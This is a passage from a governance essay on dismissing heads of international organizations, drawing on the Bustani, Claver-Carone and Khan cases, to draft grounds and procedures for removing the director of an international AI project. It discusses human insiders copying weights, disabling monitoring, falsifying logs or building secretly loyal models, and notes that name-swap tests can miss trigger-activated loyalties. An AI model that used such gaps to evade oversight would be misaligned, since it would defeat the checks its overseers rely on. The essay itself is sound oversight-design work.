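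The United States then asked for a special session of the Conference, and the State Department published its complaints on 1 April. They included poor financial management, a lack of transparency and damage to staff morale. Bustani answered the charges and blamed political pressure for the campaign against him. He alleged that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. Many observers linked the campaign to a disagreement over how to deal with Iraq's alleged weapons of mass destruction.

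On 22 April the Conference ended Bustani's appointment with immediate effect, by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The United States had lost in the Council a month earlier. The Council required the votes of two-thirds of all its members, while the Conference required only two-thirds of those present and voting (Stanič 2004, *Bustani v. Organisation For the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Judgment No. 2232*). Abstentions had therefore helped Bustani in the Council but made no difference in the Conference.

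The campaign took 53 days, from the first request for his resignation to his dismissal. If the lack of a clause makes it very politically damaging for members to try to oust a head, the OPCW's members were willing to accept that damage, or to abstain and let others accept it. One case cannot show how often governments decide against such a campaign, but this one shows that a determined government can win quickly, even against a head whom every member had agreed to reappoint less than two years earlier.

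Nobody ever established whether the charges were true, so Bustani may have been a poor manager, an inconvenient one, or both. The OPCW said that some members already had doubts about his management in 2000 and had renewed his term only because no other candidate was available. Bustani replied that a year would have been long enough to find one, since the members found his successor in two months. The Conference made no findings on the charges, and its decision mentioned only a "lack of confidence" that jeopardized the organization's work.

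### Judgment 2232

Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal in July 2002. Half of the numbered paragraphs in the judges' reasoning deal with whether they could hear the case. They decided that he was an international civil servant and that his dismissal was an administrative decision, even though a political body had made it for political reasons (see the first section).

The OPCW's best precedent was an earlier case in which the Tribunal had refused to review a resolution by the plenipotentiary conference of the International Telecommunication Union. The judges saw no resemblance between the cases, because the telecommunication conference was acting as a legislature, whereas the OPCW's Conference had ended one person's appointment. They held that the Tribunal can review a decision that concerns an individual official and may have breached that official's contract, however senior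 the body that made it.

The OPCW also pointed to UNESCO, which decided in 1999 to write the Tribunal's jurisdiction into its Director-General's contract. The OPCW had added no such clause, and it argued that the Tribunal therefore had no authority over its own Director-General. The judges accepted that UNESCO had cleared up a possible difficulty, but not that every organization without such a clause had excluded the Tribunal. The OPCW had recognized the Tribunal's jurisdiction over employment disputes in 1997, and the judges held that this covered its most senior official.

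UNESCO's solution is easy to adopt, and an AI project should copy it whatever else its treaty contains. Without it, the parties to a dismissal may spend a year arguing about which court can hear the case. The OPCW suggested that Bustani could have tried negotiation, mediation or arbitration instead, but all of these required the cooperation of the organization that had just dismissed him.

On the dismissal itself, the judges agreed with the OPCW that its members had convened the special session correctly, and that the Conference had broad authority over the organization's affairs and the power to appoint the Director-General. If a power to appoint implies a power to dismiss, the OPCW had as good a claim to that implied power as any organization.

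The judges nevertheless refused to let the Conference end the appointment at will, because a fixed term protects a head's independence. They treated the term as a promise to the head, which the members had broken. People who defend leaving a removal clause out of a treaty also appeal to the fixed term, but their reason is that it limits how long the members must tolerate a bad head.

The judges allowed one exception, for grave misconduct, and only after a hearing before an independent and impartial body. Bustani had been able to reply to the American charges, but only before the governments about to vote on them, and the judges found that he had "no procedural guarantee".

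This exception is narrower than it looks. The judges regarded dismissal as a punishment, so it is unclear what members could lawfully do about a head who was in a coma, or who was honest but incompetent. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no provision for dismissal for misconduct, and the judges did not explain where that power would come from. A conference of governments can hardly count as an impartial body when some of those governments are the accusers. An organization without a removal clause would have to set up a suitable panel during the crisis, while the accused head was still running the secretariat.

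The Tribunal ruled on 16 July 2003, almost fifteen months after the dismissal. It set aside the Conference's decision and ordered the OPCW to pay Bustani what he would have earned until 12 May 2005, less any sums he had already received on leaving. He had also asked for a million euros for the injury to his reputation and feelings, and intended to give that money to the OPCW's technical assistance programme. The Tribunal awarded him 50,000 euros for the injury and 5,000 euros in costs.

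Bustani did not ask for his job back, and the judgment had no effect on who ran the OPCW. His successor, Rogelio Pfirter, had taken office in July 2002 and stayed for eight years. If Bustani had asked to return, both men might have been able to claim the post of Director-General, because a court had annulled Bustani's dismissal and the members had chosen Pfirter to replace him.

### Whether a court should have decided the case

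Jan Klabbers, a scholar of international organizations, and other lawyers have criticized the judgment. They argue that the member states made a political decision about who should lead their organization, and that the Tribunal reviewed it as though it concerned any other employee's contract. The *Casenote* on the judgment makes a similar point and adds that the ruling may take the law in a new direction, because it appears to allow judges to review the acts of an organization's highest political body.

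The critics have a serious argument that an organization may be unable to function if most of its members have lost confidence in its executive head, even if the head has a good contract. The head's decisions affect every member state. A national parliament can remove a prime minister without proving misconduct, and few people would want an employment court to review the vote.

But the comparison with a prime minister has weaknesses. A prime minister who loses a confidence vote can usually stay in politics, lead the opposition and fight the next election, while an executive head has no party or voters. The Chemical Weapons Convention also forbids the Director-General to take instructions from any government, and that rule offers little protection if a government can have the Director-General dismissed for ignoring its wishes.

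The result was also more modest than the criticism suggests. The judges made the members compensate Bustani for breaking the fixed-term contract they had offered him. They did not choose the OPCW's leader or order it to take him back. States that want to be able to dismiss a head without compensation can put that in the treaty or the contract, as the IMF's founders did. The OPCW's members had not done so when they dismissed Bustani.

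The critics are right about the reasoning, though. The crucial paragraph of the judgment makes constitutional arguments, based on the independence of international officials and the principles behind international organizations in general, and has little to do with pay or staff rules. The judges could have acknowledged this and asked what kind of control the members should have over the head. Because they did not, the judgment prohibits arbitrary dismissal but gives drafters little help in designing a proper procedure.

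### A director who commands AI systems

In practice, then, members can oust a head even when the treaty has no dismissal clause. If the head complains, a court may decide a year or more later that the members acted unlawfully and award the head money. An ordinary organization can tolerate this, but an AI project would find it much harder, for reasons that become clear when we apply each argument for leaving the clause out to the project's director.

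#### Protection from threats

Suppose Moreau, the director from the earlier examples, refuses to release a new model in 2032 because the safety tests are inconclusive. The two largest contributors want it released before a competitor's model comes out, but the treaty has no removal clause. They ask her to resign on 1 March, and their campaign to remove her then moves at the same pace as the one against Bustani.

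The members would dismiss Moreau on 23 April 2032. An acting director could approve the release that afternoon. The court would give its judgment in mid-July 2033, by which time millions of people might have been using the model for more than a year. If the members had published its weights, nobody could recall them.

Compensation would not deter the members either. If Moreau earned 400,000 euros a year, her pay until the end of 2034 would be a little under 1.1 million euros, and the same damages and costs as in Bustani's case would bring the total to about 1.13 million. That is roughly a tenth of one percent of a billion-euro project budget, and a few weeks' lead over a competitor could easily be worth more.

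Relying on a court has another weakness. The Tribunal hears complaints from officials about their terms of appointment, so a case depends on the dismissed official's willingness to bring it. Moreau might prefer a generous settlement. Members who had opposed the release could not use her contract to challenge it, and neither could the public. If she did complain, the judge would decide whether the project had treated her lawfully, and might never consider whether the model was safe.

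Leaving out the clause therefore gives a cautious director little protection once a campaign to remove them has begun. It might still discourage some governments from starting one, but the incentive would be stronger in an AI project than at the OPCW, because ousting the director could bring an immediate commercial or military advantage.

#### The fixed term

The argument that members can wait for a bad head's term to end holds only if the damage builds up slowly. Damage from mismanagement often does, since two more years of weak budgeting will cost about twice as much as one.

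A director with authority over powerful AI systems could do most of the harm in a single decision, such as copying the weights to an outside group or switching off the monitoring of a model in training. If the members discovered on 1 March 2032 that Moreau was planning something like this, her term would still have 34 months to run. A shorter term would not solve the problem. Even with a one-year term, the members would wait six months on average for it to end, and a director who needed reappointment every year would have little independence.

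#### The awkwardness of the subject

Negotiators for an AI project would have the usual reasons to avoid discussing dismissal. They might also avoid it because the state that supplies most of the computing power may expect to choose the first director and may see a removal clause as an attempt to take that choice back.

However, postponing the discussion makes it harder. Before the appointment, members can debate the rule in general terms, and most of them do not know whether a future director will favour or obstruct their interests, so they have a reason to want a rule that is fair in either case. Once a director is in office, any proposal for a dismissal rule looks like a proposal to dismiss that director. The OPCW's members had to decide on the procedure and on Bustani's future at the same time, and the country that wanted him removed chose the forum.

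The concern that a removal clause would insult candidates seems exaggerated. The IMF and the World Bank have been able to dismiss their heads without giving a reason since the 1940s, and they have still attracted eminent candidates. WHO's Director-General signs a contract with a dismissal clause at the start of every term. If a candidate for director of an international AI project objected to any form of removal, that would be a reason for members to worry about giving the candidate so much power.

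#### Implied powers

Without a removal clause, the members of an AI project might well still have an implied power to dismiss the director, but after the Bustani judgment the extent of that power is uncertain. A director who wanted to stay would therefore have respectable legal arguments, even if she were making them to gain time. She could point out that the treaty contained no power of dismissal, that no independent body had heard her defence, and that the best-known judgment on the subject had gone against the organization.

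While the directorship was in dispute, the engineers and guards at the data centres would have to decide whose orders to follow. An ordinary secretariat can function through a few weeks of confusion about who is in charge, but in an AI project one disputed order could start a training run or move the weights to another country. The dispute could also divide the member states. When the Soviet Union and its allies refused to recognize Trygve Lie as UN Secretary-General, they could boycott him, but they did not control his offices. A member that refused to recognize the AI project's new director might keep the old one in charge of any data centre it hosted.

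Earlier heads did not test this. Lie resigned, Hammarskjöld promised to accept the members' decision, and Bustani asked for compensation instead of reinstatement. A removal clause has to work on a director who, unlike these three, does not behave as a loyal official would.

An AI project's treaty should therefore contain a removal clause, but the IMF's rule would be worse than no clause if the director were cautious. Members in a hurry to release a model could lawfully dismiss Moreau, and she would have a much weaker claim to compensation than Bustani had. The rule would still be an improvement if the director were reckless, because everyone would know at once that her authority had ended. To work well in both cases, the clause should specify grounds for removal that a reckless director would meet and a cautious one would not.

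## Choosing the grounds for dismissal

The drafters must next decide whether the members may dismiss the director at will or only for cause. A for-cause clause can protect a cautious director, but if it is badly worded it will also protect a dangerous one.

### Removal at will

The best argument for removal at will is that it lets the members act before they have proof. Suppose they see a one-in-five chance that Moreau, the director from the earlier examples, is secretly giving one government access to the project's models. If keeping a dangerous director is nine times as harmful as ousting a sound one, they should dismiss her, since any chance above one in ten justifies dismissal. But nobody could honestly find her guilty of misconduct on a one-in-five chance. Removal at will also covers failings that the drafters did not foresee.

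The Inter-American Development Bank used a rule of this kind in 2022. Its current treaty, which the Dutch government publishes on Overheid.nl as *Overeenkomst tot oprichting van de Interamerikaanse Ontwikkelingsbank* (1959), still requires no reason for dismissing the president, but it requires more votes than the original text did. Governors with a majority of the total voting power must support the dismissal, including a majority of the regional members' voting power.

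Thirty of the bank's 48 governors had elected Mauricio Claver-Carone, a former Trump administration official, as president in September 2020. An anonymous letter led to an ethics investigation in April 2022 (Medley 2022, *Race on for top job as Nigel Clarke-led board sacks IDB president*). The investigators concluded that he had broken ethics rules by giving his chief of staff a 40 percent raise, and that the two had probably had a romantic relationship (Associated Press, *IDB axes chief after ethics probe*, Jamaica Observer). Claver-Carone called the allegations false.

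All 14 executive directors recommended dismissal. The governors began voting electronically on 22 September and reached the required majority on 26 September, and Claver-Carone lost his post that day. Under a for-cause clause, he could have argued that the relationship was only probable, not proven, or that the raise was not serious enough to justify dismissal, but neither argument mattered under the bank's rule.

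The rule also makes it hard to know why the governors dismissed him. The bank's statement gave no reason (Humes 2022). The US Treasury, quoted by DW, complained that he had created a climate of fear among staff, which is a different charge from the one about the raise. There were also political motives. The Biden administration had been pressing for his removal, and Medley reports that he had tried to reduce the power of large members such as Argentina and Brazil.

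The United States, Argentina and Brazil together held nearly 53 percent of the votes, according to Latin Post's *Inter-American Development Bank Directors Unanimously Vote to Remove Trump-Picked Chief* (2022). All three are in the region, so they could have met both voting requirements without any other member's support. They needed other members only to make up the quorum, which is more than half of the governors with two-thirds of the voting power. The investigation and the directors' unanimity suggest that the governors had a good reason to dismiss Claver-Carone. But the three governments could have dismissed him just as lawfully for reducing their influence. Under the treaty, the president owes his duty entirely to the bank, but a president who acts on that duty has no protection from members who want him to serve their interests instead.

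### Removal for cause

A for-cause clause can protect the director from a large majority, which a demanding voting rule cannot do. If nearly all the members want to release Moreau's model before a competitor's comes out, they can meet any threshold for removing her short of unanimity. If the treaty also requires a ground for dismissal, they have to accuse her of something specific, and she can try to show that the accusation is false.

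The drawback is that a careless director who breaks no rules may stay until her term ends. Suspension doesn't help in her case, because there is no allegation to examine.

An AI project should still require a ground for dismissing its director. The members would be most eager to remove her when she was blocking a valuable release, which is when her independence would matter most.

### What "for cause" means in American law

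Intelsat's treaty allowed its board to dismiss the head "for cause" but did not define the phrase. American law has long used the same phrase, and the Supreme Court decided two cases about it on 29 June 2026.

Congress has usually let the president dismiss members of independent agencies only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", which roughly mean poor performance, failing to do the job, and wrongdoing in the job. In 1935 the Supreme Court upheld limits of this kind for the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. President Trump later removed Rebecca Slaughter from the commission over policy differences alone, as 6abc's *Supreme Court allows Trump firing of FTC commissioner* reported. In her case, the Court overruled the 1935 decision by six votes to three, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the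 Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss at will the officials who exercise it.

The second case concerned Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. The law lets the president dismiss a governor "for cause" without listing any causes. In August 2025 Trump tried to dismiss Cook, alleging that she had made false statements about mortgages she took out before joining the bank. The director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency had accused her of naming two properties as her main home to get better loan terms (Smith, 2026, *Supreme Court Cooked Trump’s Efforts to Remove Fed Board Member Lisa Cook*).

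In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the government argued that any concern about a Federal Reserve governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence was cause for removal, although it accepted that a "mere policy disagreement" was not. Cook, the governor, argued that only poor performance in office or ineligibility for the post would count. Five of the nine justices rejected both definitions and set a "substantial threshold", which depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the official's duties. The main question is whether the stated cause shows that the official is unfit for the post, or whether the president simply wants a "more congenial" replacement.

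The Court let Cook stay in office during the litigation because the president had not given her proper notice and a chance to respond. It did not decide whether he had cause to dismiss her.

#### What carries over to a treaty body

The constitutional argument in Slaughter's case does not apply to an international organization, which has no president and no Article II. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* also quotes the majority's argument that officials must answer to the president so that the president can answer to the people. An AI project needs a chain of accountability too, but its director answers to several governments that want different things. Being accountable to all of them is different from obeying whichever ones have the most votes at the time.

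The Slaughter decision could matter more if the United States built the project alone. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers that possibility and recommends that Congress create a board of technical experts with binding authority over the training of new models. If such a board exercised executive power, the president could now probably dismiss its members at will. A treaty could give a director or a board protection that Congress may no longer be able to offer. Its drafters would have to ensure that the director did not also hold a US government post, because the president might be able to remove the director from that post.

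The test of unfitness in Cook's case is worth borrowing, and drafters can write both of its elements, seriousness and a connection to the job, into a treaty. Leaving "for cause" undefined for judges to interpret is much riskier. The American justices could draw on common-law cases going back to 1615 and still declined to define the term fully. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), Justice Thomas, in dissent, thought it required "nothing more than what the plain meaning suggests". The members of an AI project would come from several legal traditions and would have no common law to rely on.

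The traditional American list is not a good substitute. "Neglect of duty" and "malfeasance" are reasonable grounds, but hostile members could accuse any director of "inefficiency" if she delayed a profitable model to run more tests.

### A test of proper functioning

The OAS Charter allows removal when the organization's proper functioning demands it. This test covers illness and incompetence, but members can also create the ground themselves by boycotting the head. The Charter partly addresses this in another article, where members promise not to try to influence the Secretary General's work. A government that boycotts a Secretary General to force a change of policy breaks that promise. But the removal article does not stop the Assembly from treating the resulting paralysis as a reason for dismissal. A drafter who wanted to keep the test could add that members may not rely on a disruption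 that a member caused.

The members of an AI project may also disagree about what proper functioning is. Some would think the project was functioning properly if it produced better models than its competitors, and others only if it stopped whenever the safety tests were unclear. By satisfying one group, Moreau could lead the other to conclude that the project was not functioning properly.

### Defined misconduct

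The International Criminal Court has the most detailed wording of the three. Article 46 of its founding treaty (Public.Law, *Rome Statute*) leaves the definitions of serious misconduct and serious breach of duty to the court's *Rules of Procedure and Evidence*, which the members adopted in 2002.

Under Rule 24 of that text, misconduct at work is serious if it is incompatible with the official's functions and causes, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the administration of justice or the court's internal functioning. Examples include damaging leaks, abuse of office to obtain favours, and hiding facts that would have disqualified the person from the post. Conduct outside work counts as serious misconduct only if it is grave and causes, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the court's standing. A serious breach of duty means gross negligence or knowingly acting against one's duties.

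The example about hidden facts addresses the problem in Cook's case. Something a director did before taking office would be grounds for dismissal only if she concealed it and it would have kept her out of the post. Opponents could not use just anything they found in thirty years of tax returns and mortgage forms as an excuse to remove her.

The harm requirement suits an AI project less well. A draft from the United Nations (1999) covered conduct that "could cause" serious harm, and the adopted rule narrowed this to conduct that is likely to cause it. Suppose Moreau switches off the monitoring of a model for a night, and experts put the chance of a disaster at 2 percent. She could argue that this was not serious misconduct because a disaster was unlikely. Returning to "could cause" would cover her conduct, but also almost everything else a director does with a powerful AI system. It is better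 to prohibit specific acts without requiring proof of harm.

The court's rules are also lenient about disobedience. Rule 25 treats repeatedly ignoring lawful requests from its presidency as less serious misconduct, although it can count as serious in some cases. In an AI project, ignoring a single order to stop a training run could be the most serious misconduct a director ever commits.

Detailed definitions of misconduct do not prevent disputes over removal. In 2026 three judges advised the ICC's member states on whether UN investigators' factual findings about the Prosecutor, Karim Khan, amounted to misconduct under the court's rules. Khan denied the allegations, which reportedly included sexual harassment and retaliation. According to the International Federation for Human Rights' *Q&A on the Disciplinary Proceedings involving the ICC Prosecutor* (2026), the judges reportedly found no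 misconduct or breach of duty, but a committee of member states sent the case to a removal vote. On 24 July, 82 states found that Khan had committed both serious misconduct and a serious breach of duty, which ended his term. Laucci (2026), a defence lawyer at the court, calls the proceedings "outlandish". The judges and the states may have disagreed more about the proof than about the definitions. The definitions did at least require the states to find wrongdoing, which the Inter-American bank's governors never had to do.

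The table applies the three wordings to Moreau.

| What happens in 2032 | "For cause" | "Proper functioning" | The court's definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| She refuses to release a model because the tests are inconclusive | Arguable, if the board calls it disobedience | Yes, if large contributors stop cooperating | No |
| She trains a model in secret and nothing goes wrong | Probably | Arguable | Yes, if she knew she was breaching a duty |
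| She spends too little on security but breaks no rule | Arguable | Yes | Only if she was grossly negligent |
| A stroke leaves her unable to work | Unclear | Yes | Yes, under the separate ground of inability |

The court's approach gives the best results in the first two rows, which matter most for an AI project. In the third row, the result depends on how careless she was. Gross negligence is a demanding standard, so some mediocre directors would keep their jobs until their terms ended.

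### Grounds for the director of an AI project

A treaty for an AI project could say that the members may dismiss the director only if the director:

1. knowingly, or through gross negligence, trains or deploys an AI system without an authorization that the treaty requires
2. knowingly fails to carry out a valid order to pause
3. knowingly hides a reportable safety incident from the governing board
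4. falsifies or destroys logs or evaluation results, or gets someone else to do so
5. knowingly builds a system, or lets others build one, that serves a particular person or state against the project's lawful decisions
6. becomes unable to do the job and is unlikely to recover within six months
7. commits other serious misconduct, which the treaty defines much as the International Criminal Court does.

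The seventh ground is there because heads of organizations also commit ordinary misconduct. The cases against Claver-Carone and Khan concerned their treatment of staff, and none of the first six grounds would have covered either case.

**Unauthorized training or deployment.** The evidence would be the board's register of approvals and the data centre's records of which jobs ran, for how long, and on whose credentials. "Deployment" has to include use inside the project, because a model can be stolen or misused before any outsider has access to it, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out.

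A hostile member could stretch this ground by treating a minor experiment as a training run, so the treaty needs a size threshold. The companies' own thresholds vary. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that OpenAI's safety framework called for new evaluations each time "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) doubled, while Anthropic waited for a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind for a sixfold one. A reckless director could evade any threshold by splitting one large run into several small ones, so the treaty should add related runs together.

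**Disobeying a pause order** should be the easiest ground to prove. The board needs a written order, a record of when the director received it, and data showing that the computers kept running after the deadline.

Hastings-Woodhouse wants both technical staff and leaders to be able to trigger an emergency pause, which is sensible for safety. But if any one government could issue a binding order to pause, it could demand that Moreau shut down four data centres in ten minutes and then accuse her of disobedience. An order should count only if it comes from a body named in the treaty and the director can physically carry it out. She should also be allowed to keep security and monitoring systems running.

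Proving that the director hid a safety incident would require a message or witness showing that she knew about it, and a reporting deadline that she missed. Much of this evidence would have to come from staff. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a protected channel for dissent, through which a representative can speak for an anonymous employee.

Failure to report an incident will be the easiest of the seven grounds to abuse until somebody lists the incidents that must be reported. A large AI project might log thousands of odd results a week, and after an accident it would be easy to find one that the director had seen and not reported. The treaty therefore needs such a list. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a project to name the exact capabilities that staff must report and the tests that detect them, and found no existing law or company framework that did this well enough.

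**Altering logs or evaluations.** Investigators could compare the project's logs with copies that the director cannot access. They could also compare the files' digital fingerprints, short codes that change if anyone edits a file. An independent team could rerun a suspicious evaluation, though a different score would not by itself prove dishonesty.

Scientists correct faulty tests all the time, and a hostile member could call any correction a falsification. Moreau would be safe from that accusation if the rules let her correct a result as long as she kept the original and recorded the reason for the change. This ground should not require proof of harm, since a director who destroys the logs may destroy the only evidence of what she was hiding.

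The best evidence that an AI system had been made loyal to one person or state would be an instruction telling engineers to build in that loyalty, or training examples that taught it. Testers could also give the model identical requests under different names and compare its responses. These tests could miss a loyalty that appears only after a secret signal, so a clean result would not clear the director.

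This accusation is easy to make against almost any system. A model trained mostly on American text may favour American views even if nobody planned it, and every model gives some administrators more control than ordinary users. The words "against the project's lawful decisions" exclude normal administration, and "knowingly" excludes accidental bias. A director who learned of the bias and did nothing would be harder to judge.

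**Lasting incapacity.** Doctors not chosen by any single member would have to examine the director and estimate her chance of recovery. Dismissal on this ground involves no blame, so she should keep her pay and pension.

If the clause covers incapacity from causes other than illness, the country that hosts the project could refuse the director a visa, freeze her bank accounts or arrest her, and then propose her dismissal because she could not do her job. The clause should therefore exclude any incapacity that a member state caused. If the arrest was justified, the members could still rely on the ground for serious misconduct.

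### Conduct the clause should exclude

Members could present a policy disagreement as falling under almost any of these grounds. They could describe a delay as gross negligence, or a pessimistic safety report as a false evaluation. The treaty should therefore expressly exclude the director's opinions, advice and good-faith judgments about risk as grounds for dismissal. Even the US government accepted in Cook's case that a policy disagreement alone is not cause for removal.

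The harder case is a director who refuses to carry out a release the members have lawfully approved. If they could never overrule her, she would hold a permanent veto over a project that belongs to several countries. But if they could dismiss her for refusing, they could remove any cautious director by ordering a release they knew she would reject. A reasonable compromise is to let her decline in writing and have the board assign the task to her deputy. This keeps her in charge of everything else, including the next safety test, but it does not protect the public from a bad decision by the members, because the model would still be released.

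An unlawful instruction is different, because the director has a duty to refuse it. The OAS Charter forbids the Secretary General to take instructions from any government, and an AI treaty would need a similar rule. If one member asked Moreau for a private copy of the model weights and she refused, dismissing her would punish her for following the treaty. The director should also be protected from dismissal for refusing an order that the board has no power to give.

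This exclusion gives a reckless director an obvious defence, since she can call any order unlawful. The members can wait for an independent body to decide most such disputes, but not when the order is to pause. The director should have to obey a pause order from the proper body first and challenge it afterwards, even if she sincerely believes it is unlawful. Obeying an unlawful pause order would lose the project some days of work, whereas refusing a lawful one might do irreversible damage.

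## Investigating, suspending and hearing the director

Grounds for dismissal are useful only if somebody can establish, fairly and quickly, whether they apply. The UN's Joint Inspection Unit reported in 2020 that many UN organizations still had no formal procedure for investigating complaints against their executive heads. It asked their governing bodies to adopt one by the end of 2021.

Progress since then has been uneven. WHO's contract with its Director-General for the term that began in 2022 has no suspension clause. The International Criminal Court, which is outside the UN system, adopted detailed rules in December 2025, but its member states wrote them during a case against the court's Prosecutor.

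### The case against Karim Khan

Karim Khan became Prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in 2021 for a nine-year term. The Prosecutor heads only one organ of the court, so the judges and the registry could carry on without him, but an AI project without its director would have nobody in overall charge.

Most of the dates below come from the International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH), which later welcomed the outcome in *International Criminal Court Prosecutor's removal* (2026). The count for 1 April comes from diplomatic sources quoted in Middle East Eye's *ICC bureau to pursue case against Karim Khan despite judges' ruling*.

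| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 May 2024 | A third party reports alleged harassment by Khan to the court's internal investigators, the Independent Oversight Mechanism, who open no investigation |
| 24 October 2024 | The allegations become public, and Khan denies them |
| 11 November 2024 | The president of the Assembly of States Parties, the court's plenary body, seeks an outside investigation, which goes to the UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services |
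| 18 May 2025 | Khan goes on leave and his two deputies take over |
| 5 December 2025 | The member states amend the rules on misconduct |
| 11 December 2025 | The UN investigators deliver their report |
| 9 March 2026 | Three judges advise that the report's findings do not establish misconduct |
| 1 April 2026 | The Bureau, a committee of 21 member states, votes to continue, by 15 to 4 with 2 abstentions |
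| 8 June 2026 | The Bureau suspends Khan and refers the case to the Assembly |
| 24 July 2026 | 82 of the 125 member states remove Khan, with 13 reportedly voting against and 15 abstaining |

According to press accounts that FIDH cites, the UN investigators reported evidence of "non-consensual sexual contact" with a junior employee and of retaliation against two colleagues who had reported her allegations. Khan denies all of it. His lawyers say he is the target of a campaign to discredit him because he sought arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. FIDH replies that no public evidence connects the staff who complained to any such campaign.

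The case took 812 days from the first report to the removal. At that pace, if Moreau, the director from the earlier examples, faced an allegation on 1 March 2032, she would be dismissed on 22 May 2034, about seven months before her term ended. She would keep full authority until mid-March 2033, and would give it up then only because she agreed to go on leave.

### Who may complain

The court's internal investigators did not investigate in May 2024 because the alleged victim declined to make a formal complaint and would neither confirm nor deny the report. That is defensible in a harassment case, since an investigation can expose the person it is meant to help, but it left a serious allegation against Khan, the Prosecutor, unexamined for six months. Khan himself asked for an investigation in October, and the investigators still did not open one. Laucci argues that they misread their mandate,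 which did not always require a complaint, and notes that they had opened at least one other case without one.

Staff, contractors, auditors and member states should all be able to report the director of an AI project, and investigators should be able to open an inquiry without a report. A rule that required a victim's complaint would be useless for most of the grounds for removal in the project's treaty, because misconduct such as a secret training run has no individual victim. Some events, such as a gap in the logs or a large run that nobody approved, should trigger an inquiry automatically.

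If so many people can complain, a hostile government could file a new accusation every month and keep the director permanently under investigation. A short screening stage would stop most of this. The investigators could have ten days to reject any complaint that would not be a ground for dismissal even if true.

People who report a director also need protection. FIDH cites press reports that private intelligence firms spent months gathering personal information about Khan's accuser and her family, and that the firms also targeted the Assembly's president and a deputy prosecutor. The director of an AI project might not need to hire anyone, because the project's own systems could search staff messages for the source of a complaint. The reporting channel should therefore run on computers that the project does not control.

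### Who investigates

Internal investigators know the organization, but they may depend on the head for their budget or careers. The court had tried to avoid this by making its Oversight Mechanism answer to the member states. Even so, the office mentioned "perceptions of possible and future conflicts of interest" when it told the Bureau that it would accept an outside investigation.

Laucci suspects it was also reluctant because the court had never written the office's mandate into its internal rules. In 2018 the association of lawyers who practise at the court, whose president was then Karim Khan, warned that people under investigation might challenge the office's authority. Laucci offers this explanation only as a plausible guess, but the mandate was indeed missing from the rules, and one directive would have fixed that.

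According to Middle East Eye, the complainant had refused to cooperate with the court's own office, but she and Khan both cooperated with the UN investigators. This was an important advantage, but the UN investigation had a weaker legal basis. When it began, the court's rules allowed only the Oversight Mechanism to investigate an elected official. The member states did not authorize outside investigators until December 2025, the month the UN report arrived.

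In *Strengthening Internal Accountability at the International Criminal Court?*, Jimenez Martinez (2026) criticizes the states for changing the rules during a case, although he thinks the new rules are much better. They give an accused official the right to see the investigation report and the evidence behind it, to respond and to nominate witnesses. The old rules provided for a "full opportunity" to present a defence but did not specify any of these rights. By February 2026 it was still unclear which set of rules applied to Khan.

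An AI project could not easily borrow investigators from the UN. Investigators would have to read training logs, question engineers and perhaps test a model, and some members would refuse to let unfamiliar officials near the weights. The project would do better to appoint an independent inspector before the first director takes office. The inspector should have a separate budget, technical staff from several countries and a copy of the logs that the director cannot alter. The director should have no say over the inspector's job or access.

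An inspector who works with the director for years may become the director's friend, or come to depend on the country that supplies most of the technical staff. The treaty should include a list of outside investigators, already cleared to see the project's secrets, who can take over if the inspector has a conflict of interest.

### Who finds the facts

The process in the Khan case broke down when the investigators handed over to the judges. The UN office delivered a 150-page report with 5,000 pages of evidence. The three judges were then instructed to classify the facts in the report as serious misconduct, less serious misconduct or neither, without finding facts themselves.

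According to Middle East Eye, which saw their opinion, the judges complained that the report contained few firm conclusions for them to classify. It did not show which witnesses the investigators believed, it left contradictions unresolved, and it relied on hearsay where direct evidence was missing. The judges concluded unanimously that the findings did not establish misconduct beyond reasonable doubt.

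Khan's lawyers called this a clear conclusion in his favour, while FIDH says it did not exonerate him. According to press reports quoted by FIDH, the judges said they could not definitively state whether misconduct had occurred, and that trying to assess the findings was "almost destined for fruitlessness". They had no means of testing the case against Khan further.

The investigators met the witnesses but often did not decide whom to believe, and the judges gave their opinion without hearing anyone. The governments then voted based on the documents. An AI project should give the investigators' and judges' tasks to one panel, which would question the witnesses, hear the inspector and the director, and make written findings.

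A panel of two judges and a technical expert would be sensible, because it needs someone who can understand the logs. The court's new rules allow its panels to include people who are not judges if they have experience of misconduct cases. The members of an AI project should approve a roster before any case arises and draw the panel from it by lot, so that the board cannot choose judges to suit the accusation.

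#### How much proof

The people involved in the Khan case worked to different standards of proof. Laucci explains that UN investigators look for reasonable grounds to believe that misconduct occurred. The UN's tribunals require "clear and convincing evidence" before they uphold a serious punishment, meaning the misconduct must be highly probable. The Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which covers the court's staff, requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Laucci thinks the UN investigators never adapted their work to this stricter standard.

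FIDH questions whether the judges should have applied any standard of proof, since their job was to classify facts that others had found. The judges' instructions support FIDH's point, but doing without a standard was hardly workable when the investigators had left so many facts in dispute. FIDH also notes that the Tribunal does not intend its standard to be an "insuperable barrier" to discipline, and that nobody knows whether the Tribunal's case law on staff covers elected officials.

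The formula for the two errors in the first section shows what these standards imply. If the members should dismiss a director when the probability p that the director is dangerous exceeds O / (K + O), then a standard of proof p is right only when O / K = p / (1 − p). Courts avoid attaching numbers to their standards, so the percentages here are rough:

| Standard | Assumed probability | Harm from ousting a sound director, relative to keeping a dangerous one |
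|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | Just over 50% | Equal |
| Clear and convincing | 75% | 3 times as great |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 95% | 19 times as great |

Wrongly ousting the director of an AI project seems unlikely to be 19 times as harmful as leaving a dangerous one in charge. The members should be able to remove Moreau if the panel finds it more likely than not that she committed one of the listed acts. Taking away her pension is a punishment, so it could require stronger proof.

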